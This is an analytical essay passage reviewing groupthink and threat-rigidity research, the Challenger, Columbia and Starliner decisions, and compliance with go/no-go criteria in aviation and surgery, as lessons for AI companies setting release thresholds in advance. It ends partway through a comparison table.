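Most case studies of groupthink, including several of the Challenger launch, start with a decision that went wrong and look for the symptoms. Without also examining successes, they cannot show that the symptoms are more common in failures. If researchers found pressure to agree in 16 of 20 disasters but also in 16 of 20 successes, the pressure would not explain the disasters.

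Knowing the outcome also influences how people describe the process. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn that a group failed infer that it worked badly. The historians whose accounts Tetlock and colleagues used knew the outcomes. Careful groups can fail too. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) quotes Tetlock and colleagues as finding that policymakers in the two rescues showed far more signs of vigilance than of groupthink, but that the results were "disappointing and embarrassing".

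Esser describes a better design, a study by Herek, Janis and Huth of 19 international crises that the United States faced between 1947 and 1973. The more defects the decision process had, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. This supports the last link in the chain, from defects in the decision process to worse outcomes. The study cannot show that threat caused the defects, because all 19 cases were crises.

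Baron offered a different defense of Janis in 2005. According to *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011), Baron argued that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis envisioned. In his view, the symptoms are common even without the conditions Janis considered important, which would explain why studies fail to link them to cohesion or threat. This supports Janis's description of the symptoms but weakens the case for precommitment. If ordinary groups routinely suppress doubts, a launch team may do so no more in launch week than in any other week, and the people who write the rule in calm conditions may do so too.

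### Threat and cohesion in the laboratory

The historical cases lack calm groups for comparison, but experiments can include them. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), asked 60 groups of three students to solve a problem about an assembly line where one aging worker kept falling behind. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name and had the members list what they had in common. Other groups listed their differences. To create threat, they told some groups that their discussions would be filmed and the worst performances shown in university and corporate training courses. Raters scored each solution from 1 to 7.

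| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Threat improved the decisions of groups with little cohesion. It seemed to worsen those of cohesive groups, as Janis would predict, but that difference was not statistically significant on its own. The symptoms fit his theory less well. Members of cohesive groups said they felt more comfortable raising objections, and members of threatened groups said they were less likely to stop at the first acceptable solution. But people may not notice or admit such faults in their own group.

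In a later experiment, all 41 groups were cohesive. Unthreatened groups scored 3.66 on average and threatened groups 2.17. Turner and colleagues told a third set of groups, also under threat, that background music would probably harm their performance, although the music had made no difference in a pretest. These groups scored 3.68, about the same as the unthreatened groups.

Turner and colleagues concluded that threatened groups try to protect their image, and that having an excuse ready frees them to concentrate on the problem. They warned that bringing in outside experts or appointing a devil's advocate could make the group feel more threatened. A release rule might provide such an excuse, because a team could delay a launch to comply with it without admitting that its own work fell short. This is speculation, since the experiment tested an excuse for performing badly rather than a reason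 to delay.

The table below compares the laboratory evidence in Esser's review with the historical evidence. Tetlock and colleagues combined the last three conditions into one measure, so these conditions share a single historical result.

| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak link | Weak or no link |
| External threat | Weak link | Few tests, with effects that depend on cohesion |
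| Directive leadership | Strong link | Fairly consistent link |
| Lack of methodical procedures | Strong link | Some support |
| Insulation | Strong link | One study, mixed results |

Even the result for leadership is less impressive than it looks. *Testing the groupthink model* found in an experiment that groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts and decided faster. But Aldag and Fuller point out that a leader who discourages people from exploring other options will, almost by definition, have a group that explores fewer of them.

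### How often anyone tested the whole theory

Aldag and Fuller (1993) knew of no study that had fully tested Janis's model or whose results all agreed with it. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted only about one empirical study a year since Janis proposed the theory.

*A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model* (Park, 2000) finally included all 24 variables. Park filmed the discussions of 64 four-person groups and tested 23 of Janis's predictions, two of which held. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) adds that seven of the other results were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Nine significant results out of 23 are far more than chance would normally produce, so the conditions did affect the groups, but mostly not in the way Janis expected.

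Park's groups were formed for the study and were playing roles, whereas Janis wrote about established teams in extreme situations. Choi and Kim came closer to those conditions by surveying 108 employees in 30 company teams that had each been through a crisis in the past year. The groupthink symptoms fell into two clusters. Self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and explaining away warnings were associated with a worse decision process, but had no clear link to how well teams said they had handled the crisis. Feeling invulnerable, united and morally right was associated with better reported performance (a correlation of 0.47).

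The teams answered every question after the crisis was over, so success may have produced those feelings rather than resulted from them. The measure of the second cluster was also unreliable. Janis's theory covers only how groups make decisions, though, and a confident, united team may still be better at carrying them out.

### Threat rigidity

Groupthink requires people to seek agreement, but Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed a broader effect that does not. They argued that under threat, individuals, groups and organizations take in less information, and control passes to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. Both changes push them toward the response they have learned best. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, describe a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm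 their vital interests, which could easily include a rival's launch.

If the theory is right, a safety team could lose influence over a release just when its information matters most. The theory predicts that threatened organizations will rely on familiar responses, which doesn't necessarily mean taking more risks. A company that has always launched on schedule might hurry to meet the next launch date, while one with a long habit of thorough testing might continue to test thoroughly. Familiar responses can work well against familiar dangers, but according to *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, they often fail when a threat is large and new.

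Staw and colleagues based the theory on a review of earlier research, and later tests have given it only partial support. Aldag and Fuller describe an experiment by Gladstein and Reilly in which groups played a management game called Tycoon. Greater threat raised stress and restricted the groups' use of information, but it did not significantly concentrate influence among fewer members. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, threat had no detectable effect even on the use of information, as measured by how many facts people remembered, how many options they listed and how much further information they wanted.

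More than forty years after the theory appeared, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers often cite the theory without keeping to its assumptions. It is still unclear which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. Training may reduce the effect. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests borrowing from crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and speak up. An AI company could rehearse delaying a launch so that people under threat have a cautious response to fall back on.

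### What advocates of precommitment can claim

The evidence doesn't show that threatened groups generally decide worse than calm ones. In Turner and colleagues' first experiment, the best decisions came from groups under threat. An advocate can more safely claim that groups tend to examine a decision less thoroughly when the leader states a preference early and no procedure requires them to look further, and that threat may worsen this in close-knit groups.

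Some evidence suggests that procedures help. Esser describes a study of the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. The jury met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, which the researchers attributed mainly to its methodical way of working. In an experiment by Kroon and colleagues, groups that expected to answer for their decision found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. However, the researchers expected accountability to help groups that feared failure but not groups excited by the chance of a great success, and an AI launch could involve either feeling.

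A company can also follow methodical procedures without setting a fixed threshold. It could collect written objections before the chief executive speaks, consult outside experts, and still leave the release decision open until launch day.

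## The Challenger and Columbia decisions

NASA already had methodical procedures when it lost the space shuttle Challenger. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly, and reviewers at successively higher levels checked the work. Challenger passed every review, but on January 28, 1986, it broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

The decision to launch Challenger has two main explanations. One is go fever, a group's push to proceed with a planned launch despite signs that it should stop. The other is normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm. If go fever is the right explanation, judgment failed on the eve of the launch, which is when a rule written in advance should help. Normalization of deviance would mean that NASA's standards had been declining for years, mostly on ordinary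 working days.

### The O-rings and the waived launch constraint

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the hot gas in, with the second as a backup for the first. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both organizations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

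| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded main rings in two joints | Engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and tests showed that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot got past main rings in both boosters, and heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol called this undesirable but acceptable |
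| April 1985 | A main ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and gas eroded its backup | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The 1984 analysis left a margin of about 5%, and the flight in April 1985 exceeded the analysis's worst case by 90%. NASA concluded that a leak test had missed a faulty ring because the test pressure was too low, so it raised the pressure. But higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and both NASA and Thiokol knew that gas could pass through those holes and burn the rings.

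NASA could waive its launch constraints, though they sound like precommitments. Under a 1980 definition, a serious open problem counted as a constraint until someone solved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. In July 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a constraint over erosion in a booster joint. He waived it for all six flights before Challenger's last, and erosion recurred in the same type of joint on four of them.

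Mulloy told the commission that a constraint required him to "address" the problem at each review by showing that any new damage was within what NASA had already seen and tested. NASA's rules also required him to inform the managers above him, but they apparently never learned that the constraint existed. In January 1986, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so it didn't come up in Challenger's review.

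The constraint applied to the booster's nozzle joint, but Challenger's failure began in a field joint, which workers assemble at the launch site. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not constrained the field joints too. He replied that their main rings had eroded but had always sealed. Enforcing the constraint would still have kept Challenger from launching, because the shuttle could not fly without its nozzles.

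### The night before the launch

On January 27, NASA postponed the launch to the next morning because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah worried that cold rings would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In a test the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

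The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening from testimony. In the first call, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida began a larger teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight. NASA asked the engineers to quantify the danger, and Boisjoly said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

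George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing a new one on the eve of a launch. He argued that with a limit of 53°F, the shuttle might not fly until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then said that management had to decide. He asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason and two other executives agreed to recommend the launch.

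Thiokol gave its new recommendation at about 11 p.m. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody did so aloud. Hardy had said he would not overrule the contractor, and Thiokol no longer objected to launching. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the dispute. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

The participants also missed their best evidence. They compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. The commission included them. Field joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Challenger's rings were at about 31°F at launch. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest earlier flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.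 The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was, but this comparison would have helped Boisjoly when NASA asked him for numbers.

### The case for go fever

NASA could not keep to its shuttle schedule. It flew nine missions in 1985, planned fifteen for 1986 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that nine missions had already strained the system, and that some contract workers at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, also blamed the drive for 24 flights a year.

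The best evidence of pressure that night is that the burden of proof was reversed. Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time they had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Lund independently described the same reversal and said he only noticed it days later. Since nobody could prove that the O-rings would fail, the engineers were bound to lose the argument.

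However, Lund and Mason remembered the executives' discussion as rational and unemotional, and Hardy thought the teleconference was much like others before earlier flights. All three had reason to defend themselves, but their accounts are consistent with the commission's finding that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned six months earlier that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the O-ring problem. Executives can respond calmly to an incentive like that. The commission also looked into rumors of political pressure from outside NASA and found none.

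NASA's other decisions that day suggest that rules can withstand this kind of pressure. At midday it had called off the launch because crosswinds exceeded its launch criteria. Late that night, Mulloy reported that the weather in the booster recovery area was also outside the criteria, but that limit was only advisory, and the program manager decided to proceed. So within half a day, on the same schedule, NASA stopped for an existing, binding limit but not for an advisory limit or a new one. These are only three decisions, and managers may have thought that crosswinds were more dangerous.

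### The case for normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she thought it was an example of misconduct. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes changing her mind while working through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. In the thirteenth month, she checked three of the most controversial actions that the commission had identified as rule violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them.

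For example, members of the commission spoke as if Mulloy had ignored the constraint by issuing waivers. Vaughan writes that at NASA a constraint triggered an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster engineers' charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA had decided before the first flight that some risk would always remain and that engineers must state whether it was acceptable.

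In her account, each decision to accept damage became a precedent for the next. Engineers found a damaged ring, treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, they took its success as confirmation. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had helped write the earlier analyses. Few people outside the booster project could have noticed the trend, because arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

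A run of successful flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle program's 25th. If each of the previous 24 had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of all of them succeeding would still have been 38%.

The commission's evidence contradicts parts of Vaughan's account. Vaughan argues that Boisjoly and Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, both considered the boosters an acceptable risk before the teleconference. She points out that in a 1977 memo, the only option Ray called unacceptable was "no change" to the design. But in 1979 Ray also drafted a memo calling Thiokol's defense of the joint "completely unacceptable". Vaughan treats the word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's July 1985 memo as a routine engineering category, but in the same memo Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol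 engineer, told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the problem. He testified that he had not told the right people.

Mulloy also broke a rule by not telling higher managers about the constraint, so NASA did not follow its procedures as faithfully as Vaughan suggests. Her evidence that NASA accepted known flaws throughout the shuttle is a problem for the theory. More than 700 parts were in the same danger category as the boosters, and if NASA normally accepted flaws in all of them, that practice alone cannot explain why the boosters destroyed a shuttle.

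Vaughan accepts that schedules mattered, but thinks they shaped what everyone considered reasonable long before January 1986. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas eroding rings had no serious economic cost. Her explanation best accounts for why NASA was still flying with a joint it knew was faulty, but pressure on the night before the launch better explains why Thiokol reversed its recommendation.

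### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. When Columbia returned sixteen days later, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and the shuttle broke up. All seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the shuttle, yet the tank had lost foam on more than 80% of the flights that investigators had pictures of. Because the shuttle kept returning, managers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank as in the Columbia accident hit a booster, and NASA flew again without fixing the cause.

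NASA had also promised to launch a major section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Columbia's science mission did not visit the station, but if NASA had declared foam a serious hazard, it would have had to delay the flights that did. The board thought the deadline might have influenced how managers handled both foam strikes.

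After the strike, Columbia was already in orbit and managers had more than two weeks to investigate, so "go fever" is a poor description of what happened. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Like Thiokol's engineers, the Columbia engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

Columbia is not a fully independent test of Vaughan's theory. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents in the board's report. However, she had published the theory seven years before the Columbia accident, and the record of foam strikes does not depend on her interpretation.

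### Starliner

In June 2024, NASA sent astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and Starliner could dock only after four of them recovered. According to NASA (2026), a mission planned for eight to fourteen days was extended to 93 while engineers reviewed the flight data and tested thrusters on the ground. NASA then brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

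At the time, officials described the decision as unanimous, although one admitted to "some tension in the room". Investigators later interviewed 66 people, who described more conflict. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) summarizes their accounts. People recalled yelling in meetings, and some thought Starliner's supporters were lobbying instead of analyzing the data. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. WLRN (2026) reported that the investigators also described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant".

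NASA made the cautious choice anyway. It had advantages that the people on the Challenger call lacked: the astronauts were safe on the station, engineers had time for more tests, and another company could bring the crew home. On the way down, a thruster failed in Starliner's crew capsule, leaving one backup. If the backup had failed too, anyone on board would have died. Starliner landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived, but NASA could not have known that beforehand.

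The decision to launch a crew was harder to defend. Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk of more failures without establishing whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. The investigators concluded that NASA had accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to carry astronauts. They also found that for 41 months of the five years before the flight, a scheduled launch date was less than six months away. That left few calm periods in which to write a rule.

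NASA had a threshold for what happened during docking. Its most serious class of accident, a Type A mishap, includes any unexpected loss of controlled flight and any damage above $2 million. NASA did not apply the label until February 2026, twenty months after the docking. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and keep flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando (2026). Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said an early declaration would have made it much clearer who should decide how to bring the crew home.

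### What a rule could have changed

Challenger's launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if the launch criteria had included a 53°F limit. NASA's response to the crosswinds makes this believable, though it was easy to say after the accident. With such a limit, Lund would not have had to prove that the rings would fail. NASA would have needed a reason to override the limit, and the question of whether to do so would have gone to people who in fact never heard about the dispute.

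The existing limits weakened the engineers' case. The temperature criterion was 31°F for the outside air, and Mulloy treated the lack of one for the joints as a reason to launch. His objection to inventing criteria on the eve of a launch resembles the argument for precommitment. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treats any danger missing from its safety framework as already accepted.

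A rule set in calm conditions can protect against pressure at the time of a decision, but not against a standard that loosens while everyone is calm. If NASA had written an erosion limit in 1984, it would probably have allowed 0.090 inches, because its engineers believed that was safe. Each later revision could have looked just as reasonable. To resist this drift, an organization could compare every proposed change with the original standard as well as the latest version. It could also have someone outside the project approve exceptions, since Mulloy was able to waive his own constraint and did so six times.

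The company with nine days left could have the same problem. Suppose its last two models also did well on the biology questions, and it released both without hearing of any harm. Its staff may now regard such results as normal. If they revise the threshold next spring, they may raise it just because they are used to these results, even with no launch approaching.

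## Go/no-go criteria in spaceflight, aviation and surgery

A go/no-go criterion is a condition that people set in advance and must meet before they proceed. One example is NASA's minimum air temperature for a launch, which was 31°F when Challenger launched. For Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, it was between 38°F and 49°F, depending on wind and humidity. Airlines and hospitals also use go/no-go criteria, often enough that researchers can count how many people follow them.

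### NASA's launch commit criteria

NASA's criteria for liftoff, called launch commit criteria, cover the weather, the rocket, the spacecraft and the ground equipment. According to NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria*, the rocket could not launch through rain, or for 30 minutes after lightning less than 10 nautical miles from its path. Many of the criteria have exceptions, but NASA wrote those in advance too. The rocket could launch sooner after lightning, for example, if cloud distances and electrical fields at the ground met specified conditions. If forecasters saw a hazard that wasn't on the list, they had to report it to the launch director, who would decide. Mulloy, by contrast, had treated a missing criterion as a reason to launch Challenger.

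Engineers monitoring the rocket can call a hold, which stops the countdown clock, when a reading goes outside its limit. In the last ten minutes, a computer runs the countdown and can also stop it. To launch outside a limit, NASA still needs a waiver. Mulloy could waive his own O-ring constraint, but another organization controls some of today's limits. In September 2022, NASA had to ask the Eastern Range, the part of the US Space Force that protects the public during launches from Florida, for more time before retesting Artemis I's flight termination system. That system destroys the rocket if it veers off course. The range agreed, so an outside organization will not always refuse.

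NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) describe how the criteria worked on April 1. At 5 p.m., less than an hour and a half before the launch window opened, the range had a problem communicating with the flight termination system. NASA said it would not launch without assurance that the system would work. Engineers found another way to verify it, ran a test and resolved the problem by 5:15. Shortly before 6 p.m., NASA reported that a battery in the launch abort system seemed too warm. Engineers concluded that the sensor was probably wrong and carried on. They later extended a planned hold to finish preparations. Everyone the launch director polled said "go", and the rocket lifted off at 6:35.

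The engineers met the criterion for the termination system by other means, but the battery reading required them to judge whether the instrument was accurate. No criterion can remove that kind of judgment, but NASA limits how much of it happens at the last moment. Between six minutes and 90 seconds before liftoff, the team may hold the countdown for up to three minutes, after which it must return to the ten-minute mark. Once the final automatic sequence takes over, about 30 seconds before liftoff, any stop ends the attempt for the day, so nobody has to decide whether a fault is small enough to fix quickly.

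Stopping the Artemis launch would have been inconvenient but not disastrous. News4JAX's *Historic Artemis moon mission must blast off during narrow launch window* (2026) lists further windows on each of the next five days, then none until April 30. NASA seems to obey its criteria often. Nobody appears to have published how often it obeys them and how often it grants waivers, but airlines provide much better data.

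### Stabilized approaches

An airliner that comes in too fast or too high may land hard or run off the end of the runway. Airlines therefore require a stabilized approach, with the aircraft on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by a certain height, called a gate. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues list typical criteria in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*. The gate is at 1,000 feet in cloud or poor visibility and 500 feet in clear weather. The aircraft must be descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute and flying no more than 10 to 20 knots above its target speed. The landing gear and flaps must be in position and the engines at a suitable power.

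If the aircraft misses any of the criteria at the gate or later, the crew must go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and usually trying again. The aim is to decide before anyone is tempted to continue. An instructor quoted by Flight Safety Australia tells students before each session which conditions will trigger a go-around, so that "the decision should already be made".

Crews almost never obey the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017) put compliance at about 3% in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation. About 4% of approaches are unstable, so in 10,000 approaches, about 400 crews should go around and only about 12 do. Earlier studies by Airbus and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, found compliance of 2% to 3%.

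Blajev and Curtis also report that going around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and potentially 54% of all accidents. Applying the 83% to all approach and landing accidents, which make up 65% of the total, gives the second figure. Runway excursions alone were 33% of accidents, so preventing 83% of them would reduce accidents by about 27%. Blajev and Curtis cite another analysis that found most approach and landing accidents preventable, but they concede that such studies are somewhat subjective.

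### Why crews continue

The consulting firm Presage surveyed 2,340 pilots for Blajev and Curtis's report to find out why pilots disobey go-around rules. Some had landed from some unstable approaches and gone around from others in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe either their latest such landing or their latest such go-around.

Pilots who described a landing rated the instability as less risky or unmanageable than those who described a go-around (2.4 versus 4.2 on a six-point scale). They also tended to consider their company's criteria unrealistic, and fewer than half thought the company would reprimand them for landing. Only 13% remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 56% of the pilots who went around.

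Pressure seems to have played a smaller part. Pilots rated its influence on a four-point scale:

| Influence on the decision | Went around | Landed |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from the company | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Commercial pressure, such as schedules | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| The pilot's experience | 2.61 | 2.68 |

Fatigue was also about the same in both groups. But people may not notice pressure or may not want to admit it, and these events had happened about three years earlier on average. The random assignment determined only which event a pilot described, not what the pilot had done. The go-arounds more often involved wind shear or a poor view of the runway, so those approaches may have been more dangerous.

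Another explanation is plan-continuation bias, the tendency to stick to a plan after changed circumstances require a new one. The NASA psychologist Judith Orasanu and her colleagues studied accidents that American investigators had blamed partly on crews. In most of the faulty decisions they examined, the crew had continued with the original plan despite signs that they should change it. Orasanu pointed out that these signs are often ambiguous and get worse gradually, so there is no clear point at which to make a new decision. Pilots may also underestimate the risk if they have got through similar conditions before, and they want to arrive on time.

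Key Dismukes, also at NASA, examined 19 American airline accidents with Benjamin Berman and Loukia Loukopoulos in *The Limits of Expertise* (2007). They argued that the bias gets stronger as a crew gets closer to finishing. Pilots are also busiest near the runway, so they have little attention left for reconsidering the plan. They suspected that other skilled pilots could have made the same mistakes as these crews.

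Accident studies leave out crews who continued and landed safely. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) avoided this problem in their study of storms near Dallas–Fort Worth airport by using radar and flight records for ordinary arrivals. Pilots were more likely to fly through a storm when they were close to the airport, running late or following another aircraft. This fits plan-continuation bias, although a pilot who is late also has more to gain from continuing.

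Managers did little to correct the problem, partly because few of them knew about it. Of the 128 managers whose answers Blajev and Curtis analyzed, fewer than half said they knew their airline's compliance rate, and those who gave a figure put it at 34% on average. About nine in ten worked at airlines that routinely analyzed flight data, but many airlines set their systems to report an approach only if it broke more than one criterion, even though breaking one required a go-around.

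### When disobeying makes sense

Pilots may be right to land from an unstable approach if the criteria for a stable one are too strict. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives 51 accidents in 38.7 million airline flights in 2025. If 4% of approaches were unstable and 97% of those continued to landing, crews made about 1.5 million landings from unstable approaches. Even if all 51 accidents had followed unstable approaches, that would be only about one accident per 29,000 such landings.

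Going around has its own risks. Blajev and Curtis report that, by crews' own accounts, one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Such an outcome is usually far less serious than an accident, so this figure is not directly comparable with an accident rate. Still, Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew would not necessarily be safer if it went around after every small deviation.

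This cannot excuse all the disobedience, however. The pilots who had landed tended to agree afterwards that they should not have. CAST's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), from a safety group of government and industry representatives, gives more recent American data. It reports that fewer than 5% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Among approaches that the group classes as "egregious", the figure is 18%, after a recent rise. Pilots do respond to greater danger, but they still land from about four in five of the worst approaches. If they ignored the rule only when it was too strict, they should go around much more often in these cases.

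Blajev and Curtis proposed making the criteria more realistic by separating the goal of a stable approach from the limit beyond which pilots must go around.

| Height | What the crew should have achieved | If they have not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Landing gear and flaps in position | Say so, and continue only if they can be stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Fully stable | Say so, and continue only if they can fix it by 300 feet |
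| 300 feet and below | Still stable | Go around |

Campbell and colleagues, from the FAA and NASA, tested whether the lower limit would be safe. In their first simulator experiment, 36 airline pilots had to land from unstable positions, whatever they thought of the approach. They landed about as well when they started at 300 feet as at 500 feet, but significantly worse from 100 feet. The researchers simulated turbulence and a wet runway, so the result should hold in better weather. But the pilots had no passengers or schedule to worry about.

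Of 24 pilots who later tried a version of the new criteria, 14 found them acceptable and 12 would have changed the 300-foot limit. In the first experiment, all but two pilots had said they were satisfied with their own airline's existing criteria, which makes it harder to blame low compliance entirely on unrealistic rules.

Air Canada went further and set its limit at 200 feet. Its *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* claims that 74% fewer unstable approaches now continue to landing, although the rates it gives, 1.10 in 2019 and 0.36 later, imply a fall of 67%. A lower limit reduces violations by definition, because an approach that becomes stable at 250 feet no longer breaks the rule. But landings at high speed fell by about 80%, which suggests the flying improved too. The airline made the change as the pandemic began, so other factors may have contributed.

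Porter Airlines, also Canadian, mainly changed what pilots say. The pilot monitoring the instruments used to stay silent at 500 feet unless it was time to call "go around". According to Gronlund's *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*, that pilot must now say "stable" or name the deviation at both 500 and 100 feet. Porter also promised not to blame crews for going around and began monitoring the results. Its go-around rate rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. Crews also go around for other reasons, such as traffic on the runway, so the increase does not show how much compliance improved, and we cannot tell which change mattered most.

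### Surgical checklists

Hospitals use the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist to try to prevent mistakes. The team goes through the items aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has received antibiotics. Nobody is supposed to go on to the next stage until the team has dealt with every item.

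Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain part of the change. The share of patients for whom teams carried out all six of the basic safety steps tracked in the study rose from 34% to 57%, so teams still often missed at least one step, even in a closely watched trial.

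Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no clear benefit when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. They compared operations from the three months before each hospital started with those from the three months after, more than 200,000 in total. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both differences could have arisen by chance. The checklists may have reduced deaths modestly, but the results rule out a reduction as large as Haynes and colleagues found. Ontario's hospitals already had few deaths, which left less room for improvement.

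The Ontario hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. Other studies make this plausible. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the checks before the first cut. No team completed all 13 checks, and teams completed four on average. Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations in five British hospitals. Teams attempted the checks before the first cut in 87% of operations but the final checks in only 9%.

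Completing the whole surgical checklist may matter. In a Dutch hospital, van Klei and colleagues (2012) found that after teams began using the checklist, the odds of death fell by more than half for patients whose teams completed it, but did not fall for patients whose teams completed only part of it. This is weak evidence that completing the checklist saved lives, because teams may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

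### What seems to make people obey

The table compares the three fields on five features that might affect compliance.

| | Rocket launches | Airline landings | Surgical checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Mostly numbers | Numbers | Mostly yes-or-no questions |
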